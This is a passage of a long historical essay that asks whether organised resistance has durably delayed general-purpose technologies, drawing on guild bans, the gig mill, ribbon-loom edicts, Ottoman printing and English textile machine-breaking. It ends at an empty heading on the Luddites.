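# Has organised resistance ever durably slowed a general-purpose technology?

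## What counts as a general-purpose technology, as resistance and as delay

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts them with a better bread oven, which only makes bakers more effective.

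New technologies of every kind have met organised opposition. Guilds and monarchs banned machines, workers smashed them, governments refused to license them, unions bargained over them, and protest movements campaigned against them. In England, such opposition dates back at least to 1551, when Parliament banned the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap on woollen cloth. The most recent cases are the attempts to slow artificial intelligence in 2026. Many of the technologies spread anyway. It is much less clear how long their opponents delayed them, and over how large an area, because the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a general-purpose technology, as resistance and as delay.

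### Which technologies qualify

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1995 paper and gave three criteria for it. The first two, as Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them, are that the technology should spread to most sectors and that it should improve over time, and so become cheaper to use. The third is that the sectors using it invent new things with it. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) call this "innovation complementarity" in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*.

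Clifford Bekar, Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey give a longer list, of six characteristics, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The technology evolves together with a cluster of supporting technologies. It enables later inventions that would otherwise be impossible or uneconomic, and some of those transform politics and social life as well as the economy. It has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude.

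Unlike Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, they treat productivity gains as a possible consequence to look for, not as part of the definition. Their example is the laser. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use it, and it made many new things possible, but it caused no upheaval in the wider economy because it fitted into the existing structure. Their narrow definition requires a technology to have many uses, as electricity does. Their broad definition requires only that it be widely used, so it also includes the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship and the railway, each of which does one generic thing for nearly everybody.

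People have objected to almost every part of this. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, an earlier book by the same three economists, wondered why their list included ships but not the screw, which goes into almost any mechanical device. Cave and colleagues reject the test of "no close substitutes" because electricity, which everyone accepts as a general-purpose technology, faced hard competition from gas companies for the household market in the 1930s. The economic historian Alexander Field doubted that the category picks out anything special. Field pointed out that the cotton gin had large effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen is trivial despite being general in purpose. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen doesn't qualify because it has plenty of substitutes, and that any category defined along a continuum will have disputed cases at its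 edge.

The broad definition is more useful for a history of resistance, mainly because it includes railways. Steam, railways, electricity and computing all qualify under it, but the power loom and the threshing machine do not. Each of those machines applied power from steam, water or horses to one job in one industry. A labourer who smashed a threshing machine attacked one application of power, while engineers could go on improving steam engines in mines and mills. A thirty-year delay to the loom is therefore not a thirty-year delay to steam. Nuclear power is a contested case, since its main product is electricity, which other fuels also supply. Bekar and colleagues count biotechnology as an emerging general-purpose technology, and Kishtainy thinks artificial intelligence probably is one.

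### The hindsight problem

General-purpose technologies start out crude, so nobody can be sure of identifying one when it first appears. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, but that the date it began to qualify is debatable. A technology has to spread to qualify, so one that opponents suppress early is never counted.

The list includes only technologies that survived, which biases the record towards failed resistance. Organised resistance has never permanently stopped a general-purpose technology, but this is true by definition, because a technology that was stopped would not be on the list. We therefore can't infer from it how strong resistance has been.

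Costs tend to fall as producers gain experience, so if a product never reaches mass production, nobody learns how cheap it could have become. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, describes such learning effects as the outcome of "an experiment never performed". He asks whether airships would have become safe and fast if aviation had not switched to fixed-wing aircraft between the wars, and whether steam cars could have competed if Volkswagen and Toyota had put steam engines into their mass-produced models.

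Not every abandoned technology was suppressed, though. Bekar and colleagues think hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential of a general-purpose technology but fell short because their efficiency never rose far enough. The missing cases include both suppressed technologies and ones that failed on their merits, and nobody knows the proportions.

Counting years of delay as well as permanent stops removes part of the bias, because a technology that survived may still have arrived late. Including technologies whose final standing is unsettled, such as nuclear power or human cloning, also helps. Some bias remains because we cannot yet measure the full delay to a technology that opponents are still holding back, and those delays may be the longest. Mokyr holds that technological change has usually been very slow or absent, that vested interests continually threaten progress, and that the rapid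 change of the modern West is the exception. If that is right, most successful resistance took place in societies where no new industry grew up for historians to write about, and we cannot test this using the surviving cases.

### Resistance and friction

Organised resistance is collective action to stop or slow a technology through laws, guild rules, strikes, protests or sabotage. It often comes from incumbents, meaning workers, firms or officials whose income or power depends on the existing technology.

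Mokyr has a neat explanation of why they so often act outside the market. A customer can vote for a new technique by buying it. A customer who dislikes it can only decline to buy, which has the same effect as indifference and does nothing to stop the neighbours. People who expect to lose therefore look for some other way to decide the matter. Mokyr writes a society's decision rule as a weighted mixture:

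G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

G_M is the verdict of the market, G_V is the result of a popular vote, and G_D is the verdict of some smaller body with the power to decide. Mokyr's examples of such a body include a parliament, a court, a panel of experts, a dictator and a violent mob. The weights α and β are the shares of decisions made by the market and by the smaller body, respectively. Opponents can fight a particular machine, or they can try to change the weights by moving decisions from the market to a body they control. A guild changes the weights when it wins the right to approve all new tools, perhaps long before anyone proposes a machine it dislikes.

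Resistance also differs in the stage it aims at:

- **Invention.** Opponents try to stop the research, for instance through a moratorium, an agreed or legally imposed temporary halt.
- **Production.** The design exists, but opponents keep people from building it, as when a government refuses a railway its charter.
- **Use.** The machine is on sale, and a guild rule or a union contract keeps it out of the workshop.

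How far a delay can spread depends on the stage at which people resist a technology. A ban on use works only where somebody enforces it, so a long local or national delay can coexist with fast progress elsewhere. Blocking an invention could in principle delay it worldwide, but only if nobody elsewhere comes up with it. Mokyr separately distinguishes opposition to an invention in the economy where it originated from opposition to a technique already tried in another country. Historians can study transfers more easily because they can compare the resisting country with the one that went ahead. Some opponents want a different new technology from the one the market would pick and have no attachment to the old ways.

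Friction is anything that slows a technology without anyone intending it to, and it is common. An essay by Roots of Progress (2024), a publication on the history of technology, describes how slowly steam power spread. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, ships and locomotives took about a hundred, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not mills. It burned so much fuel that it was economical only where energy was cheap, as at a coal mine, and it was far too heavy to put on a vehicle. These limits were enough to delay adoption without opposition from any guild or parliament. Friction also slowed the electrification of factories, which took about fifty years.

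A long wait before a technology spreads is therefore no evidence of resistance. Showing that resistance caused a delay requires identifiable opponents, an effective act such as an enforced ban or a successful strike, and a comparison, ideally with a similar place where the same technology met no opposition. Even then, the effect of resistance is hard to separate from the effect of small gains to employers. Opponents probably win most easily where a machine offers employers little, and it would have spread slowly in those places anyway. Any figure for a delay depends, explicitly or not, on an estimate of what would have happened without the resistance.

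### How to measure a delay

Delay is how much longer a technology took than it would have without organised resistance. A delay of twenty years or more, about one generation, counts here as durable. The threshold is a convention, and another author could reasonably choose ten or thirty years.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users, often follows an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt early, then the majority follow, then the laggards. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957, and Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, set out the standard logistic form. In slightly different notation it is:

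s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, r is the speed of the spread, and t0 is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Resistance can change K, r or t0. A ban that later lapses delays the start of adoption and therefore t0. Rules that make each new installation slow or expensive reduce r. Permanent exclusion from certain trades or regions lowers K.

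The value of r determines how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Adoption reaches 10% when exp(−r(t − t0)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 / r years before t0. By symmetry, it reaches 90% ln 9 / r years after t0. The rise therefore takes 2 ln 9 / r years, or roughly 4.4 / r. That is about 22 years if r is 0.2 a year and 44 years if r is 0.1.

The size of a delay depends on the milestone used to measure it. The table shows the delay, in years, in reaching 10%, 50% and 90% of a technology's potential users under three possible effects of resistance. Without resistance, the technology would have reached all of these users, with r = 0.2.

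| Effect of resistance | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start postponed by ten years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| r halved, same date for the first 10% | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| K halved, same r and t0 | 4 | never | never |

The middle row shows no delay if the technology is dated by its early adopters, but a durable one if it is dated by near-universal use. In the bottom row, early adopters get the technology only four years late, but half the potential users never get it. A claim that resistance delayed a technology by thirty years therefore means little unless it specifies the level of adoption being measured.

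The logistic curve counts adopters and ignores how much each of them uses the technology, so a mill with one electric motor counts the same as a mill with a hundred. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies did not spread in a logistic way once intensity of use was measured. The formula is therefore better treated as a tool for thinking about delay than as a law. Still, two of its three parameters resemble measures used in later work. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and approximates their diffusion with a common curve that shifts sideways and up or down from country to country. The sideways shift represents later arrival, while the downward shift resembles a lower ceiling and represents less intensive use, which barriers to adoption can cause.

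### The normal adoption lag

Countries normally adopt technologies long after their invention. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place. The best-known estimate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, by the economists Comin and Hobijn (2010), which finds an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. A working version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), sets out the method in full and puts the mean at 47 years and the median at 35.

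Comin and Hobijn's data run from 1820 to 2003 and cover ships, railways, cars, aircraft, telegraphs, telephones, electricity, steel, computers and medical scanners. The data record how much of a technology a country used each year, for example the tonnage of its steamships, and Comin and Hobijn infer the adoption date from the shape of that series. In their model, use grows quickly just after adoption, because each new version of the technology adds a lot when few versions exist, and then grows more slowly. If growth is still slowing quickly in one country but has already levelled out in another, the first country must have adopted the technology more recently. They fit the curve to American data, assume it has the same shape in every other country, and solve for the adoption date. They date the invention of steam and motor merchant ships to an American patent of 1788, and estimate that the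 United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

The method gave plausible and precise estimates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data. For most of the others, it implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention.

The average also hides a steep trend. For every ten years later that a technology was invented, Comin and Hobijn found, the lag was 4.3 years shorter. Fink and colleagues extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries and got a mean of 41 years, with very different figures for different inventions:

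| Technology | Invention date used | Mean lag (years) | Standard deviation across countries (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles (cotton spinning) | 1779 | 117 | 61 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 37 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 21 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 2 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 4 |

A claimed delay is best compared with the usual lag for that technology, or for others of its era, rather than with the overall average of 45 years, because some technologies vary much more between countries than others. A twenty-year delay to a country's railways would fall within the ordinary variation, while the same delay to its personal computers would be ten standard deviations.

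Subtracting the usual lag from a country's actual lag doesn't isolate the effect of resistance either. In Comin and Hobijn's model, higher barriers to adoption produce a longer lag, so their estimates already include the effects of any organised resistance, combined with those of poverty, war, missing skills and other obstacles. The model also assumes that every country's adoption curve has the same shape as the American one, so it has no separate measure of slow spread. If opponents let a technology in on time but then slowed its spread, the estimate could easily show a late start instead.

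Local delays barely show up in national figures. Suppose the weavers of one town keep power looms out for twenty years while the next town fills its mills with them. The country's output of cloth hardly changes, and the delay appears only in the first town's records.

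## Guild rules and royal bans before 1800

Most resistance to machines before 1800 was local, and much of it came from craft guilds. A guild was an association of master artisans in one trade, usually in one town, and a city council or ruler backed its authority. Apprentices and journeymen (trained workers who were not yet masters) had to obey the guild but were not members (Epstein 1998, *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*).

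In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie (2014) describes the powers a guild could use against a new technique. The most basic was licensing. Only a master could practise the craft independently, so an inventor from another trade had no right to sell what a new machine made. Many guilds also set detailed rules for how members must make a product, mainly to catch unlicensed producers, but a new method could break these rules even if they weren't written to stop it. Minimum prices stopped innovators from undercutting their rivals. French makers of precision instruments worked under output quotas and limits on staff, which left them little reason to buy a machine that multiplied output. Guilds also inspected finished goods, and in 1661 one German guild refused to put its seal on Jacob Zeyher's cheap cloth, although he insisted that customers wanted it that way.

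Guilds' control of apprenticeship had a slower effect. Guilds decided who could learn a trade and made apprentices spend years on one set of techniques, so every master stood to lose from a machine that made those techniques worthless. Ogilvie quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who feared that a shoemaker with new tools, making 70 shoes a day where others made 20, would ruin 100 or 200 other shoemakers.

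If its own rules were not enough, a guild could ask the town council or the crown to ban a machine outright. Rulers had reasons to listen, since guilds lent them money, helped them collect taxes and gave them political support. But rulers could refuse, and guilds in larger cities often couldn't enforce their own rules. Vienna had more than 10,000 master artisans in 1736, and according to Epstein only 32% of them belonged to a guild. A ban in a guild's rule book is therefore weak evidence that a machine was absent from the town.

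### The gig mill

Finishing was one of the last steps in making woollen cloth. Workers brushed up the surface into a soft nap and then trimmed it level. Brushing by hand, with the spiky heads of teasel plants, was slow. A gig mill brushed the cloth by passing it over a turning drum. According to the Old Lawnmower Club's *Gigging Mill Patent No. 4189*, machines for raising and trimming the nap let fewer people treat more cloth each day.

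Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, calls Parliament's 1551 ban a classic case of successful resistance. The machine had appeared in the first half of the century, and the finishing workers opposed it fiercely. Mokyr finds traces of it in the seventeenth century under the name "mozing mill", but considers it clear that the authorities enforced the law until the last decades of the eighteenth. After heavy lobbying from both sides, Parliament repealed the ban through the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809*, which received royal assent on 15 June, as it cleared away old regulations on wool.

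The ban formally lasted 258 years. If Mokyr is right about enforcement, it was effective for about 230 of them, which would make it one of the longest recorded delays for any machine.

There are reasons to doubt this. London's clothworkers complained about gig mills in the reign of Charles I, which suggests the mills were still in use, and in 1640 commissioners looking into the decay of the cloth trade listed the mills' continuing use among its causes. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reports that clothiers in Gloucestershire had used similar machinery for some time before 1802, when its arrival in neighbouring Wiltshire set off riots.

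The evidence from Yorkshire is weaker than it looks. The Yorkshire Dictionary's *gig* entry gives several eighteenth-century mentions from the West Riding, the county's main textile district. The clearest is a 1788 record from Hunsworth that lists "giggs for raising of cloth" alongside carding engines, which fits Mokyr's dating well enough. In 1760 or 1761 a Wakefield clothier, who evidently knew of a raising mill that some people called a "kig mill", wrote of imitating it by working a shaggy cloth on a sand-covered barrel instead.

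The earliest mention is a Latin entry from Sowerby in 1730 about someone erecting a fulling mill or instrument for "perching and burling", which ordinarily meant inspecting cloth and picking out knots. The 1551 Act used the same two words for the mills it banned. The Latin reads like a charge in court, so the entry may record an attempt to enforce the ban. Together, these mentions show that people in Yorkshire knew of the gig mill decades before the repeal, but not that it was common there.

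Even if gig mills were rare in Yorkshire, the reason may have been the county's cloth rather than the legal ban. William Hirst, a Leeds manufacturer, claimed that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 could not withstand gig-finishing, while cloth from the West of England could. His explanation is plausible, though he had a reputation to promote, since he also claimed to have made the first Yorkshire cloth that could withstand it.

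It is also unclear whether the gig mill of 1800 was the machine that Parliament had banned in 1551. If it was a later and better design, the ban cannot have delayed it by two and a half centuries, because it did not exist for much of that time. A parliamentary committee of 1806 spent little effort on this question and focused on whether the machine damaged cloth. Once its members were satisfied that it worked at least as well as hand work, they declined to support the workers' demand for enforcement.

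The best evidence that resistance mattered comes from Gloucestershire and Wiltshire, where the same law applied but clothiers used the machine in only one county. The ban and workers' willingness to invoke it probably caused a durable delay in parts of the West of England. The claim of a 230-year national delay is much harder to defend. The ban also did not hold back water power in general, since clothiers could still use it to full (clean and thicken) their cloth.

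French officials resisted similar machines without prompting from a guild. Epstein reports that artisans in Languedoc devised machinery like the gig mill in 1728, and that the state's cloth inspectors destroyed it. In 1732 the inspectors opposed a device very like the flying shuttle, a tool for faster weaving that an English inventor introduced a year later. Clothmakers at Clermont in Languedoc were using the flying shuttle by 1748, so the delay was at most about sixteen years.

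### The ribbon loom

The ribbon loom wove several ribbons at once. Governments tried to suppress it in more places than any other machine of the period. In London, the version that weavers called the Dutch or engine loom was up to eight times as productive as a hand loom. It threatened a trade in which many small masters owned little besides their skill.

The authorities in Danzig suppressed a loom of this kind around 1579. Secondo Lancellotti, an Italian abbot, wrote that the mayor feared for the weavers' jobs and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Lancellotti's book did not appear until 1636, and the murder may be a legend.

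| Place | Restriction | What followed | Longest possible legal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig | Suppression around 1579 | A patent in Holland in 1604 and use in London by about 1614 | Unknown |
| Leiden | Town ban after riots; the loom had arrived in 1629 | National permission, with conditions, in 1661 | 32 years |
| Cologne | Town ban in 1676 | An imperial ban on top of it in 1685 | Unknown |
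| Saxony | Imperial ban in 1685, renewed in 1719 | Open use allowed in 1765 | 80 years |

Hamburg's senate went further and had a loom burned in public. In London, the ordinary members of the Weavers' Company, the city's weaving guild, fought the loom, but wholesalers and richer master weavers brought it in anyway. According to Epstein, guilds were typically divided like this over a machine, because the masters with capital could hope to own it while the poorer ones expected to compete with it.

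The delays in Leiden and Saxony both count as durable if the bans held, which is uncertain. Saxony allowed *open* use in 1765, which suggests that some weavers were already using the loom quietly. The loom also flourished outside the reach of the imperial edicts. Around 1670, according to the Historisches Museum Basel, weavers in Basel reconstructed a design from Haarlem. Cottage weavers in the countryside worked the looms, and the city grew rich and gained an edge over its French competitors. German states went on banning the loom for another two or three generations.

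### Printing in Europe

Printing is the first technology discussed here that counts as general-purpose, at least on the broad definition. When the press spread in the 1460s, guilds of scribes opposed it, but they soon failed and did not delay it for long. Mokyr attributes their failure to the enormous benefits of cheap books and to scribes' ability to find other work as clerks.

The printers then formed their own guilds, which Mokyr thinks were far more effective and froze printing technology until the Industrial Revolution. His example is Wilhelm Haas of Basel, who wanted to build a heavier press with metal parts. The city's master printers used the law to stop it in 1772.

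One case in one city is too little evidence for a claim about three centuries, though. England offers a rough comparison. Its law limiting the number of master printers lapsed in 1695, yet nobody there built a successful iron press until Lord Stanhope around 1800. Something other than guild rules, perhaps the cost and quality of cast iron, must have held back the metal press in England, and may have done so in Basel too.

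Epstein also cites an estimate that labour productivity in the book trade of Lyon, where guilds were strong, rose by roughly 750% between about 1500 and 1572. Nobody knows how the printers achieved this. They may have reorganised the work without changing the press, in which case Mokyr could still be right about the design of the machine. But a trade that improved so much in seventy years was not stagnant overall. The printers' guilds probably delayed Haas by some years in Basel, and the evidence that they had a larger effect is poor.

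### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The longest delay to printing, if it was one, was in the Ottoman Empire. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and Armenian printers followed in 1567. But no Muslim printer set up a lasting press for books in Ottoman Turkish until Sultan Ahmed III gave Ibrahim Müteferrika permission in 1727, more than 270 years after Gutenberg. Historians have often said that Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515.

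*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) attributes the delay to how Ottoman sultans stayed in power. A ruler whose subjects see him as legitimate can collect taxes cheaply, with little force. The sultans got much of their legitimacy from religious scholars, whose standing depended on their control of religious learning. Mass printing would have weakened the scholars and so made the empire more expensive to rule. Guns posed no such threat, and the sultans adopted them quickly. By the eighteenth century the sultans had other sources of support and could allow printing, though Müteferrika's licence still excluded religious books.

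The historian Kathryn Schwartz doubts that Ottoman sultans banned printing. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Schwartz traces the story of the bans to European writers and finds no surviving decree of 1485 or 1515 to support it. Later historians repeated the story, assuming that any society without presses must have forbidden them. The empire had a large and well-organised manuscript trade, and readers may simply have been content with manuscripts.

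Events after 1727 give Schwartz's view some support. Müteferrika printed about seventeen titles before dying in the 1740s, and the press then stood mostly idle for decades. If a ban had been holding back a large demand, we would expect printing to surge once it ended. This evidence is limited, however, because the licence excluded religious books, which were probably the largest part of the market. The exclusion also shows that the state restricted printing after 1727. Printing certainly lagged during the two centuries before, but it is unclear how much of that delay was due to resistance. If Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin are right, this is the strongest case before 1800 of a state durably delaying a general-purpose technology across a whole empire, but if Schwartz is right, most of the delay came from friction rather than resistance.

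### Lathes and muskets

Guilds occasionally opposed inventions that later became basic to all manufacturing. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith built an improved lathe with a slide rest, a support that holds the cutting tool steady and moves it along the work. Mokyr reports that the city council, under pressure from the guild of red-metal turners, made the inventor promise not to sell the lathe outside the craft, and later threatened to imprison the person who sold it. Slide-rest lathes became standard equipment for engineers only around 1800. The council's order kept a promising machine from other trades that might have found uses for it, but it may not explain the 240-year delay, since few workshops before 1800 needed such accurate metal parts.

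Interchangeable parts are a better-documented case. A gunsmith normally filed each part of a musket to fit its neighbours, so replacing a broken part took a craftsman. Before and during the Revolution, the French gunsmith Honoré Blanc tried to make parts uniform enough to fit any musket. France's armourers resisted, partly because they objected to losing control over the work. Mokyr, in the 1997 essay on the politics of technology, notes that artisans repeatedly fought employers' efforts to standardise products, from cotton cloth to musket balls. In 1789 a crowd in the gunmaking town of Saint-Étienne wrecked the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had taken an interest in making tableware by machine.

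Manufacturers later used interchangeable parts for clocks, sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and the method became known as the American System. Mokyr cautiously suggests that the opposition in France may explain the name. Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, had seen Blanc's work in 1785 and reported it home, so the resistance in France did not keep the idea from spreading.

American armouries had government money and no guilds to fight, but they did not make guns with truly interchangeable parts until the 1820s. Making parts that accurately was very hard with the tools available. Blanc might have succeeded sooner with cooperative armourers, but large-scale success in France in the 1790s seems unlikely. Resistance therefore delayed the technology in France at most, and possibly only briefly.

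### Did guilds hold back technology overall?

Economic historians disagree about whether guilds slowed technology on balance, and examples of individual bans can't settle the question. Ogilvie argues that guilds did slow it. Guilds organised so much of industry that some of their members were almost bound to invent things, but innovation was no greater where guilds were strong and often greater where they were weak. By 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy had moved to small enclaves without guilds. The new machines of England's Industrial Revolution appeared in Manchester, Birmingham and other towns without guilds, rather than in the old boroughs that had them.

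Epstein defends the guilds, arguing that their main purpose was to make apprenticeship work. A master who trained a teenager for years risked losing him to a rival just as the training began to pay, and an apprentice risked not being trained properly. The guild enforced the bargain on both sides. Skilled workers trained this way carried techniques from town to town. Labour productivity in high-quality woollen cloth, a trade under guild control, rose by about 240% between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries.

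Epstein adds that there were sensible reasons for some famous cases of obstruction. Makers of fine cloth refused the fulling mill in the late thirteenth century because early mills damaged good fabric, and their opposition faded once the machine improved. In other cases the state, rather than the guilds, was responsible. Venetian dyers, wool weavers and shipbuilders tried to cut costs in the seventeenth century, but state regulators stopped them to protect the city's reputation for quality.

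The ribbon loom does not fully support either side. In *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, Pfister (2008) accepts that guilds opposed new techniques in particular circumstances but warns that historians overgeneralise from this. The study, published in Epstein and Prak's (2008) collection *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800*, ends with the paradox that guilds trained the weavers whose skills helped the loom to spread, even where guild members opposed it. Ogilvie praises Leiden for limiting or banning textile guilds and for its long record of innovation, but the city also banned the ribbon loom, which is awkward for Ogilvie's argument. Rioting weavers could evidently get a machine prohibited without much help from a guild.

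Mokyr sees no contradiction between spreading skills and blocking machines, and this seems right. Thorough training in existing methods passes on small improvements, but it also gives craftsmen a strong reason to fight machines that would replace them. Epstein's own account implies that craftsmen should welcome inventions that save materials or reward skill and resist those that save labour, as most machines of the Industrial Revolution did.

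Ogilvie's evidence on the overall effect of guilds is better because it compares the same industries with and without them. But towns without guilds, such as Manchester, had other advantages, including coal, water power and room to grow, which weakens the comparison. Even if guilds did reduce innovation across Europe, nobody has shown how many years they delayed any general-purpose technology.

### Competition between cities

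A guild could control its own town but not the next one. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2020) build a theory of industrialisation on this fact in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*. They argue that market size matters less than whether guilds in different places compete for the same customers.

A guild has less reason to block a machine once a competing town uses it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a town's weavers make 1,000 ribbons a week by hand, and that a new loom halves the labour needed for each ribbon. If the town is isolated, cheaper ribbons might raise sales to 1,200. Making them would take only as much work as 600 ribbons did by hand, so 40% of the work would disappear, and the guild does best to block the loom. Now suppose that a nearby town already has the loom and sells ribbons in the same markets. The hand weavers might then sell only 300 ribbons. Adopting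 the loom could leave them as much work as making 600 ribbons by hand, twice what they would have if they blocked it. The guild now does better to adopt the loom, even if its members' opinion of machines hasn't changed.

For this to happen, goods must travel cheaply between towns, and no single authority can control all the towns. Desmet, Greif and Parente use the theory to explain why England industrialised nearly two centuries before China, although China's market was very large. In their account, competition between towns became intense enough to undermine resistance much earlier in England than in China.

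Ogilvie finds that, within the German-speaking lands, English textile machinery arrived first in the Rhineland, where small states lay close together and an entrepreneur who met guild opposition in one could get a factory permit from another. It also came early to Saxony, whose rulers had been weakening the guilds since the sixteenth century.

Opponents could respond by seeking a ban over a wider area. The imperial edict of 1685 banned the ribbon loom across the German cities, so a weaver in one no longer had to fear lawful competition from the next. England's gig mill ban was national from the start. Japan went furthest. Mokyr holds that its Tokugawa rulers eliminated the making and use of muskets, though other historians think they only restricted them. The country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, so no rival army forced the rulers to reconsider for more than two centuries.

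Competition also worked slowly. Basel had the ribbon loom for about 95 years before Saxony openly allowed it. In many places governments ended the guilds' power before competition did, and Pfister argues that their motives were usually political rather than industrial. Revolutionary France abolished its guilds in 1791. Rulers in Austria, Württemberg, Bavaria and Silesia went on protecting guilds of merchants and craftsmen, which were still blocking new techniques well into the nineteenth century.

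## Machine-breaking in the textile trades, 1760s to 1820s

In the 1760s, most workers in the English textile districts had no guild strong enough to keep new machines out. They petitioned Parliament, went on strike, sent threatening letters and sometimes smashed the machines. Over the next sixty years, crowds attacked new machines for spinning, weaving and finishing cloth. None of these machines was a general-purpose technology, but they were central to the early Industrial Revolution, and the Luddites who broke some of them remain the best-known opponents of technology.

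### Wrecking as wage bargaining

People who broke machines did not always object to them. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) distinguished two kinds of wrecking. In the first, which he called "collective bargaining by riot", workers damaged an employer's property, including machines, to win a dispute over wages or conditions. Northumberland miners, for example, burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise. In the second, workers objected to the machine itself, usually because it saved labour.

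Wage bargaining by riot suited trades in which people worked at home, scattered across many villages. These workers had no strike funds, and a neighbour could quietly keep working through a strike unless his loom was broken. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes a coal strike near Newcastle in 1789 in which miners smashed the pumping engines at several pits. Deep mining was impossible without such engines, so the miners can hardly have wanted to get rid of them.

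If a crowd broke machines to raise wages, the machines' return afterwards doesn't show that the crowd failed. Only wrecking aimed at the machines themselves tests whether workers could delay a technology, and Hobsbawm thinks this was less common than its reputation suggests. Workers were selective about which machines they resisted. Printers accepted power-driven presses after 1815 with little trouble, because the presses did not threaten their position, but later fought typesetting machines.

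### Spinning machines and the first power looms

The spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once by hand. According to Horn's *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005), a crowd dismantled the first one built by its inventor, James Hargreaves, in 1767. In late 1768 and early 1769, rioters around Blackburn and Bolton burned more jennies and pulled down weavers' houses that contained them. This resistance did not last because, as Griffin explains, the cotton industry was growing fast enough to employ the people the jennies displaced. Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire and started again.

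The riots of 1779 were more bitter, because manufacturers had begun to install larger, powered machines. A crowd around Blackburn destroyed the carding engines, which prepared fibres for spinning, and every jenny with more than 24 spindles. It spared the smaller jennies, which people could use at home. Another crowd attacked Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning mill at Birkacre, near Chorley. Two attackers died of gunshot wounds and a third drowned, but the crowd came back and destroyed the mill. Griffin finds that the riots delayed the large machines in Lancashire, though for less time than in Somerset, where protests in 1776 and 1781 prevented widespread use of the jenny until the late 1780s. The Somerset delay was therefore ten to thirteen years.

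Leicester may have had a longer delay. In 1787 a crowd there attacked machines that Joseph Brookhouse had built to spin worsted, a smooth woollen yarn, by Arkwright's methods. Horn reports that the attack seems to have discouraged mechanised spinning in the city for a generation. A delay that long would count as durable, but the claim is hard to check because Horn gives no date for the machines' return and no comparison with a similar town.

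Manufacturers were slower to adopt the power loom. Edmund Cartwright invented one around 1787, and a Manchester factory installed 24 of them. The factory burned down in 1792, and Horn blames angry handloom weavers. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, dates the fire to 1791 and says only that the circumstances were suspicious. Horn cites Alessandro Nuvolari, who considers the fire the main reason for the delay.

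This seems unlikely. Randall describes Cartwright's loom as unsuccessful and says power looms became economically viable only by 1811, and only for coarse calico. A fire in Manchester could not have stopped manufacturers in other towns from buying profitable looms. The fire may have discouraged some experiments that would have improved the loom sooner, but nobody has shown that it caused a delay of anything like nineteen years.

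### The Wiltshire shearmen

Resistance lasted longer in the woollen trade of the West of England, partly because of how employers there organised the work. Yorkshire workers soon accepted machines for scribbling, an early stage in preparing wool, when they arrived in the 1780s. Scribbling was one of several jobs a journeyman there did in a small clothier's workshop. In the West, specialised men made their whole living from scribbling, and they fought the machine when a manufacturer at Bradford-upon-Avon tried to introduce it in 1791.

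The western shearmen were also specialists. They raised the nap of woollen cloth and trimmed it with heavy hand shears. Two machines threatened their work. The gig mill, still illegal under the Act of 1551, raised the nap, and the shearing frame worked the shears. In April 1802 two clothiers at Warminster in Wiltshire installed gig mills. Their workers went on strike, and shearmen at other mills followed. Over the next few months they sent threatening letters, cut down one clothier's trees and burned hayricks, barns and several mills.

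John Jones, who owned a six-storey factory at Staverton, asked for military protection and provocatively installed shearing frames. Armed guards held off the crowd, which broke only the windows. The shearmen's supporters also failed to get the courts to declare the machines a nuisance. The authorities never identified the main culprits, and Hobsbawm notes that many small masters sympathised with them.

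The campaign worked for a time. Many owners stopped using the machines, and Griffin finds that clothiers other than the keenest innovators did not adopt gig mills or shearing frames for several years.

### The Luddites

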